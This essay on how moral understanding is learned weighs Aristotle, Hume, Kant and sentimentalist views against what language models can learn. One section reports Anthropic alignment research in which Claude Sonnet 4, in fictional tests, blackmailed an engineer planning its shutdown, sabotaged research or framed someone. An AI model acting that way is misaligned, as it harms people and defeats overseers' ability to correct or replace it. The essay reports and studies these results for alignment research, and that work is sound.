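The philosopher Julia Annas develops the comparison with crafts in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011). She thinks repetition isn't enough to learn a skill, because the learner has to want to improve and understand what to copy. An apprentice electrician who only copies the wiring of one room will get it wrong in a room with a different layout, so he needs to know why the wires run where they do. Annas also distinguishes skill from routine. Someone who drives the same way to work each day can do it mindlessly, while a good pianist plays just as fluently but keeps responding to the music. The pianist no longer thinks through her reasons, but Annas expects an expert to be able to give them when a student asks.

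The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer, thought that giving reasons belongs to the lower levels of skill. They described five stages, from novice to expert. A beginning driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, a better driver also listens to the engine, and an expert changes gear without thinking about it. As evidence, they had the chess master Julio Kaplan add up numbers read out at about one a second while he played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan still more than held his own. The brothers thought ethical skill develops in a similar way. A child begins with "never lie", learns exceptions, and becomes an adult who tells the truth or lies as the situation demands, without consulting a principle. If pressed for reasons, she will fall back on her beginner's rules, which no longer describe what she does.

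This is close to the disagreement between Hills and Sliwa over Julie, who acts well but explains herself badly. The chess experiment shows that Kaplan didn't need to reason in words while playing, but he might still have been able to explain a move afterwards, which is all Annas requires. People also have to explain themselves more often in moral life than in chess. The son may want to know what the nurse told his father and why. If all she can say is that it felt right, he can't tell whether she acted from skill or prejudice, and she may not be able to either.

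### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had better evidence about when to trust such a feeling. Klein had spent years studying people with impressive intuitions, such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had studied the mistakes of confident professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on more than they had expected. Intuition becomes reliable if the environment contains stable patterns and people get enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Nurses in neonatal wards can sometimes recognise an infection in a premature baby before a blood test detects it, and they soon learn from the test whether they were right. People who pick shares have far less to learn from but may feel just as sure. Kahneman and Klein concluded that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

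They also retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor famous for predicting typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting the patients.

Moral experience can mislead people in the same way. A nurse who tells dying patients comforting lies sees them relax, and they die before they can find out, so every case seems to confirm her judgment. She sees their relief, and perhaps her colleagues' approval, but neither means she did right. Whole societies have had this problem. A slave owner's son learned how to own slaves through plenty of practice and prompt correction.

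Moral experience can still be useful, because a job can give good feedback on one task and almost none on another. Anaesthetists, for example, quickly see the effects of what they do, whereas radiologists may never hear whether they read a scan correctly. The nurse finds out at once if she has frightened the man or if he would rather not talk, but she may never find out whether she should have told him. So ten years on the ward should make her much better at having honest conversations, but only somewhat better at judging when to have them.

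Aristotle's remedy for bad practice is a good teacher, but that leaves open how the teacher came to be right. An adult who has "the because", an understanding of why actions are right, can do better by asking whether the reasons people gave her hold up. Examining reasons seems to deserve more weight than the Dreyfus brothers gave it. In chess, losing exposes a bad intuition whether or not the player can explain it. Where nothing like losing exposes mistakes, people have to find them largely by examining reasons.

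### Learning from other people's lives

Novels and testimony offer some experience at second hand. In *Love's Knowledge* (1990), Martha Nussbaum argued that novels such as those of Henry James train readers to notice particulars and broaden lives that would otherwise be too narrow. A reader also has no stake in the story, so jealousy and self-interest distort her view less. David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir pooled 14 experiments in 2018 and found that reading fiction modestly improved performance on tests of social cognition, such as working out what others feel, by about 0.15 standard deviations. Most of that reading was brief, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of reading novels over a lifetime.

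Near the end of the *Ethics*, Aristotle observes that people don't become doctors by reading medical textbooks, although the books help those who already have experience. He also thinks the young can repeat the right words about practical matters without conviction, and critics now say something very similar about language models.

Text has an advantage over practice, however, because it can record outcomes that the nurse rarely learns about. A large enough library contains accounts by sons who arrived too late, widows who discovered years later that a doctor had lied, and nurses who changed their minds. In principle, a model trained on such a library could draw on feedback that no single nurse receives.

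However, pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, whether a bigot or a saint wrote it, and not for agreeing with the wiser writers. People also write more about dramatic cases than ordinary ones. Pretraining could therefore teach a model a great deal about how people judge acts and about the consequences of those acts, without settling which of those judgments will guide its answers.

Peter Railton, a philosopher at Michigan, is more optimistic about learning of this kind. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he discusses what he calls sensitivity to ethical concerns, a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond appropriately to them. He argues that infants acquire it largely through the same general-purpose learning that teaches them about objects and language. They form expectations, notice when these fail, and build better models of what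 is happening around them. By nine months they can infer people's goals from their behaviour, and by the end of the first year they use the situation to judge whether an act was intentional. Three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason.

Babies do much of this learning by watching, because they can't do much else. Railton suggests that an artificial system might learn the same structure from human interactions, as programs already learn grammar from text without being taught the rules. He thinks the system could model what people want and give their goals weight in its decisions without having human feelings.

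The argument is weakest in explaining why a learner would give weight to other people's goals. A confidence trickster can model those goals extremely well without giving them any weight. Infants in Railton's account begin with a disposition to trust and cooperate, and in their second year they help a stranger finish a task without any reward. Railton argues that exploiters can live off a cooperative community but can't build or sustain one, so a society of learners has reasons to favour cooperation. That may explain why cooperation spreads among people who depend on one another, but it doesn't guarantee that a system trained by prediction will give anyone's goals any weight. Developers try to get language models to do so through post-training.

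### What carried over when Anthropic taught Claude why

Developers can train a model on good conduct, on reasons for it, or on both, and compare the results, which nobody could do with children. Researchers at Anthropic ran such comparisons after one of the company's earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4, behaved badly in fictional tests. In one test, the model handles a company's email and could blackmail an engineer, because the emails show that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In the other two, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Averaged over the three tests, Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22 per cent of the time.

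Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first generated similar scenarios and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model didn't misbehave. This lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. They then had a model write its responses under extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and be open about its uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. These responses discussed the ethics of the situation more often, and training on the best version of them lowered the rate to about 3 per cent.

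In the most interesting training data, a user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gives advice. The model isn't in danger and takes no action itself, so the data contains no scenarios like those in the test. A small amount of this data worked as well as 28 times as much data resembling the test.

| What Claude Sonnet 4 learned from | Amount of text (tokens, or word fragments) | Harmful acts in the three tests |
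|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios | About 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning, in similar scenarios | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice training also carried over better to a broader automated assessment, where the model trained on advice did best in the overall category of misaligned behaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests improved the test scores but not these wider results. Sonnet 4.5, a later model, was trained by Anthropic on scenarios of this kind. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, a model from the same family.

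These results fit Annas's electrician well, because a learner who has only seen correct wiring will copy how it looks. But they don't show that "the because" matters more than "the that", or that Aristotle had the order wrong. Sonnet 4 had already been through extensive post-training, in effect an upbringing, before the experiments began, so the comparison doesn't show that explanations would work without one. The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the extra instructions told the model to be transparent, respect established rules and leave final decisions to humans, and the responses may have differed in those respects too.

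The quality of the teaching mattered a great deal, much as Aristotle held that bad lyre teachers produce bad lyre players. Claude wrote the advice, then rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of how it should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful acts was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training. Another attempt used an existing model, trained to rate answers, to select good conduct in the test-like scenarios. This did even worse than the simple filter, and Kutasov and colleagues think the scoring model was itself poor at identifying appropriate conduct there.

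The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's intended character and fictional stories about AIs behaving well. Some stories included a character's inner monologue to show why it acted as it did. In one experiment, this training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later training that scored the model's answers.

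Other results suggest that the models hadn't fully learned the lesson. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the documents also answered differently depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. This gap looks rather similar to the one in Burnyeat's child, who can report what her parents taught her before she has made the judgment her own. The comparison is limited, because the difference in a model's answers is not evidence about enjoyment.

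OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from early experiments that trained a model on documents about AIs behaving well or badly. The documents about bad behaviour made the model worse in closely related tests, but most of that effect disappeared after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so their results don't contradict each other, but they do show that stories about good conduct can't be relied on to improve a model's conduct.

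Jack Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, in December 2026, he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His observation fits the failure of training on test-like scenarios. It also makes the success of the advice data look more like an exception that needs explaining than a general method. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why several of their techniques work.

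Anthropic nevertheless relies on something like Aristotle's view that people become what they repeatedly do in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. This document describes Claude's character and is used in training. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and it favours good judgment over strict rules, though it keeps a few firm prohibitions for cases with very high stakes. Anthropic argues that if it trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone mentions their feelings, even when this doesn't serve the person, Claude might learn the broader lesson that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

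Although the constitution is meant to cultivate Claude's own judgment, it says Claude should generally put not undermining human oversight ahead of its other ethical aims, because training may have given it mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone noticing. This precaution is sensible if habituation depends on the teacher and the teacher can't yet check what the pupil has learned.

### A firm character

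Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp would object that all this training produces only good behaviour. In *Can Robotic AI Systems Be Virtuous and Why Does This Matter?* (2022), they distinguish doing what a virtuous person would do from doing it virtuously, and they regard learning from rewards as mere training, of the kind that works on dogs. They grant for the sake of argument that AI systems can act, and allow that such systems may soon satisfy Aristotle's conditions of knowledge and choice. But they think present and near-future systems cannot have a firm and unshakeable character, because character belongs to a whole life and practical wisdom draws on the agent's own history.

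The comparison with dogs overlooks that Aristotle's learners also begin with praise, punishment and imitation, and that their education is moral because of what they can do by the end of it. Constantinescu and Crisp also object that a machine reaches its decisions by mathematical calculation, while ethical deliberation involves attending to particular people and contexts. But a calculation can take in any amount of detail about particular people, so describing the mechanism doesn't settle the matter. Their point about character is stronger. *Virtue and artificial moral intelligence* likewise argues that judging virtue requires considering how the disposition behind an act fares in the larger context of the agent's life, not just how that one act turned out.

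Once developers stop adjusting a model's parameters, years of conversations with people who behave badly can't permanently change its character. But its behaviour can depend heavily on the text it has just received, including the name somebody gives it.

Many people wouldn't meet this condition either. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students across a campus past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who had time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, and of those who believed they were late, 10 per cent did. Some philosophers, including John Doris, have used results like this to argue that few people have the firm characters Aristotle described. If they are right, lacking such a character doesn't show that a being has no moral understanding, since otherwise hardly anyone would have it.

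Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested one small part of what a firm character involves. Someone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B, except in unusual cases. The researchers took 100 statements about states of the world and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, which gave seven versions ranked from worst to best. A model then chose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. If its preferences are coherent, it should pick a better version at least as often as a worse one against the same alternative.

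*Incoherent Values?*, a set of slides from the researchers' laboratory, MINT, gives a simple case. A model chooses between saving one alligator from death and giving a person some amount of happiness, which ranges from a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to feeling happier than ever before. GLM-4.5, a Chinese model, twice became less likely to choose the person's happiness when the amount increased.

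Across 16 model versions, Ajayi and colleagues found that only 59.5 per cent of these seven-step comparisons stayed in order. When asked to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, the models chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. So the models could rank great happiness above mild happiness, but didn't consistently follow that ranking when they compared either with something else.

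The larger models weren't reliably more coherent. GPT-5.4 kept the order in 41.3 per cent of cases, and its smaller version, Mini, in 54.1 per cent. Reasoning before answering improved the scores of five of the six models tested with and without it, raising GPT-5.4's to 58.6 per cent and Mini's to 74.3 per cent, but it lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1 per cent.

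GLM-4.5 scored only 10.1 per cent before post-training. Part of the difference between this and scores after post-training probably comes from the measurements, so the comparison may overstate how much of a model's stable character comes from post-training. Before post-training, the researchers read the model's probabilities directly, which can reveal tiny dips that 20 actual choices would hide. The strict score also treats a dip of any size as a failure. A steadily rising or falling curve fitted these results about as well as it fitted those of the best models.

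A model can also pass the test easily by never changing its choice. If it always saves the alligator, however happy the human would be, it never gets the order wrong. Opus 4.6's choices changed notably little from one step to the next, so some of its high score may reflect fixed preferences rather than careful weighing. A person of firm character can have fixed preferences too, but a perfect score wouldn't show that those preferences were good.

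Most of the ladders cover topics such as economic policy and personal finances, and nobody gave the same choices to people, so the 59.5 per cent figure doesn't show whether models are less coherent than people. It is evidence against the idea that a settled set of values determines all the models' choices, and the models, unlike Darley and Batson's students, had no reason to hurry.

### Why the young can do mathematics

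In *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.8, Aristotle explains why young people can be good at geometry without being practically wise. Practical wisdom requires knowing particulars, which people learn through experience, and that takes time. Mathematical objects are abstractions, so a clever boy can understand them without having lived long.

AI systems' record now looks like an extreme version of that boy's. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* If Aristotle is right that someone can have mathematical ability without practical wisdom, these results give almost no reason to trust a model's advice about the dying man.

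They give no reason to distrust it either. The young person in Aristotle's example lacks practical wisdom because he hasn't encountered enough particular cases, whereas a language model is trained on descriptions of more cases than anyone could live through. Aristotle also says that a boy can't become a natural scientist, for the same reason. Yet in 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on about four decades of weather records, outperformed a leading conventional forecasting system on most measures. In weather forecasting, at least, recorded experience could replace the learner's own.

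Kahneman and Klein's conditions explain the pattern better than abstraction does. Tomorrow's weather shows whether a forecast was right, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof. About 45 per cent of OpenAI's papers came with code for such a check, according to the Xena Project (2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. Developers can therefore reward a model for being right about mathematics, even where no human knows the answer. There is no such check for what the nurse should say, so the people or models that score an answer have to rely on their own moral judgment, and the model being trained may learn their mistakes too.

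## Hume's account of feeling in moral judgment

David Hume argued that moral judgment depends on feeling, which would apply to the people who score a model's answers. He made the case in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, whose third book appeared in 1740, and again in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), usually called the second *Enquiry*. According to *Hume's Ethics* (2023), the moral theory is broadly similar in both, but the *Treatise* starts from a general theory of the mind and the *Enquiry* from judgments that people already accept. If Hume was right, a being that felt nothing could know every fact about a lie and still have no basis for calling it wrong.

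### Why reason alone moves nobody

Hume's best-known argument comes from the part of the *Treatise* called *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, and it is short:

1. Morality affects what people feel and do.
2. Reason alone never does.
3. So people can't get morality from reason alone.

Hume supports the first premise by appealing to common experience. People often do things because they think they ought to, and hold back from acts they think would be unjust.

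The second premise rests on Hume's view of what reason does, which is to discover whether things are true or false. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but a passion such as anger or hope doesn't represent anything, so no truth can contradict it. Hume thinks reason can influence conduct only by revealing that something a person would want or fear exists, or by showing her how to get or avoid it. The nurse can work out that the man will use her answer to decide what to do about his son, and that sitting down would give him time to think. Neither conclusion would make her sit down if she didn't care what happened to him.

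Hume adds that mistakes in this sort of reasoning aren't vices. If a man mistakes a nasty fruit for a delicious one and then chooses the wrong way to reach it, he has made two errors, but nobody thinks worse of his character.

Most critics attack the second premise. Reasoning can't refute a passion, because passions are neither true nor false, but a belief might still produce one. A nurse who realises she has given the wrong dose is frightened at once. Hume would say that she already cared about her patient or her job, and that the belief alone would not have frightened her. He may be right, but he could give the same reply whatever anyone did, which makes it less convincing. Thomas Nagel pointed out in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that when we credit someone with a desire because she acted, we may only be saying that a reason moved her.

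Even if the argument works, it may have nothing to do with felt experience. In their lecture notes *Reasonable preferences*, Moore and Gottlieb restate it in modern terms as the claim that morals always involve desires as well as beliefs, though they warn that this may distort Hume. Hume thought of passions as things people feel. But Semler notes that the popular account of desire now called "Humean" defines a desire by how it combines with belief to produce action. On that definition, a system could have desires without feeling anything, and Hume's argument would exclude only systems that have no aims.

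Hume's example of a being without moral distinctions fits this reading. In the second *Enquiry*, he imagines a person who cares less about the difference between other people's happiness and misery than about the difference between two neighbouring shades of a colour. Asked to choose between the prosperity of nations and their ruin, this person would have no inclination either way. Hume infers that he would be just as indifferent to kindness and cruelty. This "fancied monster" lacks any preference about how others fare. A language model trained to favour helpful answers over harmful ones isn't obviously like him, whether or not it feels anything.

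### Looking for the vice in a murder

Hume also asks what we could find if we used reason to look for wrongness. He thinks we can use it to discover only relations, as in geometry, and matters of fact.

Hume uses the example of a tree to argue that moral wrongness doesn't consist in relations. An oak drops an acorn, which grows into a sapling that overshadows the oak and kills it. The sapling stands in the same relation to the oak as a murderous child does to a parent, since each destroys what produced it. Nobody blames the sapling, so Hume concludes that the wrongness of the murder can't lie in that relation. The obvious objection is that the child meant to kill, but Hume answers that the will only causes the act and leaves the relations unchanged. This answer is too quick, because knowing who the victim is and betraying the victim's trust are also relations, and trees don't stand in them.

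Hume gives a stronger example, ingratitude, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to the second *Enquiry*. Someone who repays kindness with malice acts contrary to how he was treated, and so does someone who repays malice with kindness. People condemn the first and often admire the second, though both cases involve two people with wills and the same relation of contrariety. A rationalist can reply that the relevant relation is more specific than contrariety, but then has to explain what makes the relation in the first case wrong and the one in the second not.

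Hume asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. The reader will find motives, intentions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice. "The vice entirely escapes you," Hume writes, until you look into yourself and find a feeling of disapproval. He compares vice and virtue to colours and sounds, which the science of his day treated as perceptions in the mind rather than qualities of objects. He didn't think this made murder any less serious. He says that nothing concerns people more than their own feelings, and that the discovery should have little effect on how anyone behaves.

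The appendix gives reason a larger role. Reason has to establish what happened and where actions of that kind lead, which can take a great deal of argument. Feeling gives the verdict only when everything is known. Oedipus made a mistake of fact when he killed Laius without knowing that Laius was his father. Nero knew all the facts when he killed his mother, so people condemn him because they feel something to which he had become hardened, not because they have found a fact he missed.

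This division is hard to draw in the nurse's case. She knows that the son hasn't called, that the man has a day left and that a false yes would help him sleep. She may still have to notice that his unfinished decision is what matters, and noticing it looks more like finding something out than like having a feeling. Hume partly allows for this, since he says that moral beauty, like the beauty of fine art, often needs careful distinctions and comparisons before anyone can feel the proper response. *Hume's Two Enquiries* (2020) says that the later work presents a reconciliation between reason and sentiment. But the more of the nurse's noticing we count as reason, the smaller the role of feeling becomes, until it supplies only the final approval or disapproval.

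### From a patient's voice to a verdict

Hume explains where the feeling comes from by what he calls sympathy. He doesn't mean pity. He means the process by which feelings of any sort pass from one person to another, which he sets out in *Of the love of fame*, in the second book of the *Treatise*. On the ward it would go like this:

1. The man's voice catches when he asks about his son. Nobody perceives another person's feelings directly, so the nurse has only their signs or their causes to go on. Hume says that at a terrible operation he would feel pity and terror before it began, from watching the assistants lay out bandages and heat the irons.
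2. From the signs, she forms an idea of what he feels, which is dread that his son won't call. So far this is a fact about somebody else, like his blood pressure.
3. The idea turns into the feeling. Hume thinks that the idea of a passion and the passion itself differ only in force and liveliness. The nurse's awareness of herself is always vivid, and some of that vividness passes to her ideas of people who resemble her, are near her or are related to her. She starts to feel uneasy too. Hume compares people to strings wound equally tight, where the movement of one sets off the rest.

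Psychologists would now call the result of the second step cognitive empathy, which means working out what someone feels, and the result of the third affective empathy, which means feeling something of it oneself. Language models are fairly good at inferring from a description that a man is afraid. A Humean will mainly doubt that they have anything like the third step, though Hume's claim that all ideas are copies of earlier impressions would also cast doubt on the second.

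Sympathy alone would lead the nurse to the wrong choice. If she lies and says yes, the man relaxes and she shares his relief, so every feeling she picks up from him inclines her to lie.

Hume saw that sympathy alone couldn't explain moral judgment, because people sympathise more with friends than with strangers, yet think the same qualities equally virtuous in China and in England. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, he argues that people correct their feelings for distance, much as they correct what they see. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces, but nobody says that it has become less beautiful. When people judge someone's character, they set aside their own interests and sympathise with those who deal with that person. They also consider the effects a character tends to have, even if bad luck prevents them, so a virtuous person locked in a dungeon still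 counts as virtuous. Hume calls this taking up a general point of view. He thinks people have to do it because they would otherwise constantly contradict one another and could hardly hold a conversation.

Suppose the nurse is thinking about a colleague who tells patients whatever will calm them. The colleague is her friend, and the lies keep the night quiet, but neither fact counts from the general point of view. She considers everyone who has to deal with a nurse like that, including sons who later learn that their dying fathers were lied to, and patients who ask whether a lump is serious and need to trust the answer. The trait does harm, so she disapproves of it, even though tonight's patient is happier.

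This gives the right verdict, but perhaps for the wrong reason. The lie was supposed to be wrong because it takes a decision away from this man, who will die without ever feeling the loss. Hume can reply that we imagine a trait's usual effects even when accident prevents them, and that one usual effect of comforting lies is that people decide badly. This is closer to the right reason, but it still treats the man's case as an example of a harmful tendency, when he seems to have a complaint of his own. The difference matters because moral understanding, on Hills's account, requires the right reason as well as the right answer.

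### When judgment and feeling part

The general point of view also creates a difficulty for Hume's own theory, because people often cannot correct their feelings. A hard-working servant may inspire more affection than Marcus Brutus in a history book, but nobody concludes that the servant is the better man. Hume says that experience teaches people to correct their sentiments, or at least their language where the sentiments will not change. They blame an old crime as much as one committed in the neighbourhood last week, by which Hume means that they know they would feel as strongly about it if it were as close. In the second *Enquiry*, he compares distant virtue to a star, which people know by reason to be as bright as the sun although it gives them no warmth. He says that the moral distinctions people draw in this way are "sufficient, at least, for discourse".

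A nurse at the end of a double shift can read about a hospital in another country that lied to its patients in the 1950s, feel nothing except tired, and sincerely call the lying wrong. This weakens the first premise of the argument about motivation, because it suggests that morality affects people's conduct in general but not every time. Hume accepts something like this when he says that a badly designed house displeases him, though he might refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it.

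It also restores a role for reason. If the nurse's verdict rests on knowing how she would feel, it rests on a belief about human reactions, and people can reach such beliefs by reasoning from evidence. A being that had never felt anything could learn how people respond when they are well informed, impartial and close to the victim. It could then judge acts wrong, and its judgments might match hers exactly.

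One Humean reply is that the tired nurse does feel something. Hume held that moral feelings are often so gentle that people mistake them for ideas. This could be true, but it is hard to test because people can't detect such feelings by looking inward. A more promising reply is that the nurse knows what she herself would feel, while a being without feelings knows only what others would feel. Similarly, someone with no sense of smell can correctly tell that the milk is off by watching her family recoil, but she depends on them in a way that they don't depend on her.

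### Three claims about feeling

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports heated debate about each of Hume's main theses, and his own wording supports more than one reading. In one place, he says that to call an act vicious means that you have a feeling of blame when you contemplate it, which sounds like a report about yourself. A few pages later, he says the feeling itself "constitutes our praise or admiration". Later sentimentalists have defended at least three different claims, which have very different consequences for a being that feels nothing.

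The most modest claim is that feelings cause moral judgments. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually have a quick emotional reaction first and look for reasons afterwards. His best-known example is about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and tell nobody. Many people call this wrong, and still do after they run out of reasons. But Edward Royzman and colleagues found in 2015 that many people didn't believe the sex would be harmless, so they may have had a reason all along. Evidence from psychopathy and brain injury also bears on the causal claim. Even if feelings cause moral judgments in every human being, a being without feelings might reach the same judgments in another way.

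In *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), Jesse Prinz defends the stronger claim that feelings constitute moral judgments. He holds that to believe the lie is wrong is to have a sentiment of disapproval towards it. A sentiment, for Prinz, is a standing disposition to feel certain emotions, such as guilt if you told the lie yourself and anger if a colleague did. The tired nurse, who feels nothing at the moment but keeps the disposition, therefore still believes that the lie is wrong. A being without any such dispositions could say that the lie is wrong and predict who would be angry, but on Prinz's view it would not be making a moral judgment.

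Prinz's view requires emotions, but whether emotions must be conscious is a separate dispute. He thinks emotions are perceptions of changes in the body, and he allows that some are unconscious. On his theory, lacking a body might be a bigger obstacle for a language model than lacking felt experience.

A third group holds that moral judgments are about which feelings are fitting. Allan Gibbard's version, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), is roughly that an act is wrong if it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry. People can judge that anger is fitting without being angry, so this view allows for moral judgment without present feeling. Its defenders do have to distinguish fitting anger from useful anger. Anger at a colleague may be fitting because she deserves it, even though shouting at her across a dying man's bed would do no good.

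This third claim requires the judge to know what guilt and anger are and what merits them. It doesn't explicitly require her to be able to feel them, but some sentimentalists doubt that anyone could have this knowledge without that ability.

### Rodogno's blind woman

Raffaele Rodogno gives an argument for that doubt in *Robots and the Limits of Morality*, a chapter of *Social Robots* (2016). As Semler presents it, using the concept of wrongness correctly requires knowing when certain emotions are appropriate, just as the concept of red depends partly on the experience of seeing red. Rodogno imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the frequency of light coming from whatever she touches. She can sort red things from blue ones and make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. But she can't grasp why some colours make people calm, happy or tired, because those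 connections depend on what the colours look like. A robot without moral emotions would likewise miss part of what "wrong" means.

Semler has three replies. One is that Rodogno sets the standard for having a concept too high, since it is implausible that the woman has no concept of red just because she can't make a few inferences. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a scientist called Mary knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. People argue about whether she learns something when she first sees red, but they generally assume she already had the concept.

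Semler also doubts that the blind woman is unable to make the inferences. She can learn that blue calms people and study the neural mechanism. She might even work out that red suggests anger, because fire and blood are red. Similarly, agents can reason about wrongness without feeling moral emotions. Finally, Semler says nobody should assume that a being without feelings would misuse the concept. Whether it would may be an open empirical question, and a philosophical zombie would use the concept just as humans do.

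The reply about standards succeeds against the claim that the woman has no concept of red. It helps less with understanding, which comes in degrees and which Semler treats as a separate issue. The zombie duplicates everything a human brain does, so it has states that work just like guilt and anger but without the feeling. It might therefore show that felt experience is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that states resembling emotions are unnecessary too.

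The analogy has a further problem that favours Rodogno. The blind woman's device works because red things share a measurable property besides how they look, and because sighted people told its makers which frequencies to call red. If Hume is right about murder, wrong acts may have nothing in common except the disapproval they arouse. A being without feelings would have nothing comparable to measure. It would have to extrapolate from acts that people have already condemned, and could go wrong like the pupil who wrote 1,004. This won't worry people who think wrong acts share something reason can identify, such as disregard for another person's choices.

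### Kant's alternative

In the second *Enquiry*, Hume states the case for reason fairly before arguing against it. He observes that nobody argues that someone else is beautiful, but people often argue about whether an act was just. A prisoner on trial first disputes the facts and then tries to show that the act was lawful even if he did it. Reasoning settles the first question, so on this view there is no reason to suppose that a different faculty settles the second.

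Immanuel Kant gave the best-known theory of how reasoning could establish moral requirements. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that these requirements bind every rational being, whatever it feels. One test he proposed is to ask whether you could will that everyone follow the principle behind your act. The nurse's principle might be to give a false answer whenever it will calm a patient. If every nurse did this, and patients knew, the lie would no longer calm anyone. A familiar objection is that she can describe her principle more narrowly, as lying only to men on their last night whose sons haven't called, and trust in nurses might survive that.

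Kant's other test explains this case better. It requires people to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. The man can't agree to being deceived, because the deception works only if he doesn't know about it. By deceiving him, she manages him when he can still decide for himself. On this test, the wrong lies in what she does to him, whether or not he ever feels worse for it, a reason Hume's account had trouble explaining.

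Hume objects that it is one thing to know virtue and another to conform the will to it, and that anyone who thinks morality binds all rational minds must show why it would move them all. Kant answers that reason produces a motive of its own, respect for the moral law. Respect is a feeling, but it results from recognising a moral requirement and isn't the source of that requirement. His example is a man so overcome by grief that he no longer feels sympathy, but who still helps others because it is his duty.

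On Kant's view, a being without feelings could work out that the lie is wrong. But he also thought that moral agents must regard themselves as free, and he wrote in 1797 that a human being with no susceptibility to moral feeling would be morally dead. A Kantian could therefore accept a language model's reasoning about the lie but deny that the model is bound by the conclusion. Sentimentalists object to the reasoning itself, asking why the man's being rational should matter to anyone who doesn't already care about him. Kantians reply that the nurse can't consistently demand respect for her own choices and disregard his. Much of the remaining disagreement is over whether this reply is a point of logic or works only on people who mind being inconsistent in this way.

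### Borrowed sentiments

In his 2026 essay, Lazar asks whether a language model that feels nothing but is good at moral judgment would refute sentimentalism. He also asks whether it would support sentimentalism if a model's moral judgments turned out to depend on internal circuits that work like emotions.

If a model without feelings answered moral questions competently, some sentimentalist views would be threatened more than others. The claim that feelings cause human moral judgments would survive, because it is only about humans. Someone who thinks that moral judgments are about which feelings are fitting could welcome the result as showing that something without feelings can learn what merits anger. Prinz would say that the model wasn't making moral judgments at all, however good its answers, so its success could refute him only if there were independent grounds for saying that it was.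 The result would most clearly threaten Hume's claim that someone who examines ingratitude by reason alone will never reach any conclusion about what is wrong with it, since the model would apparently have reached one without feelings.

A sentimentalist can reply that the model relied on human feeling, because it learned from text by people who felt indignation, guilt and gratitude and recorded what provoked them. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith describes a similar process in human beings, in which reason forms general moral rules by induction from many particular cases of what pleases or displeases our moral faculties. A model could carry out this induction on other people's pleasure and displeasure.

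Hume offers an even better explanation of how feeling gets into the text. Because people use language to talk to others whose interests differ from theirs, he thinks words of praise and blame have to express the general point of view. Much of the correcting of individual feelings has therefore happened before a learner meets the words. He says that every language has one set of words with a good sense and another with a bad one, and that anyone with the slightest acquaintance with the language can sort admirable qualities from blameworthy ones without any reasoning. He was explaining why a philosopher could safely draw up a list of virtues, but his claim is also a fair prediction of what a system could learn from text alone.

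The reply preserves the idea that moral distinctions come from feeling, but weakens it. If a model can judge well by borrowing everyone else's sentiments, then some beings have to feel, but the one making the judgment doesn't, just as most people know that Australia exists because somebody else went there. Sentimentalists who want to show that each moral judge must have feelings would need a different argument.

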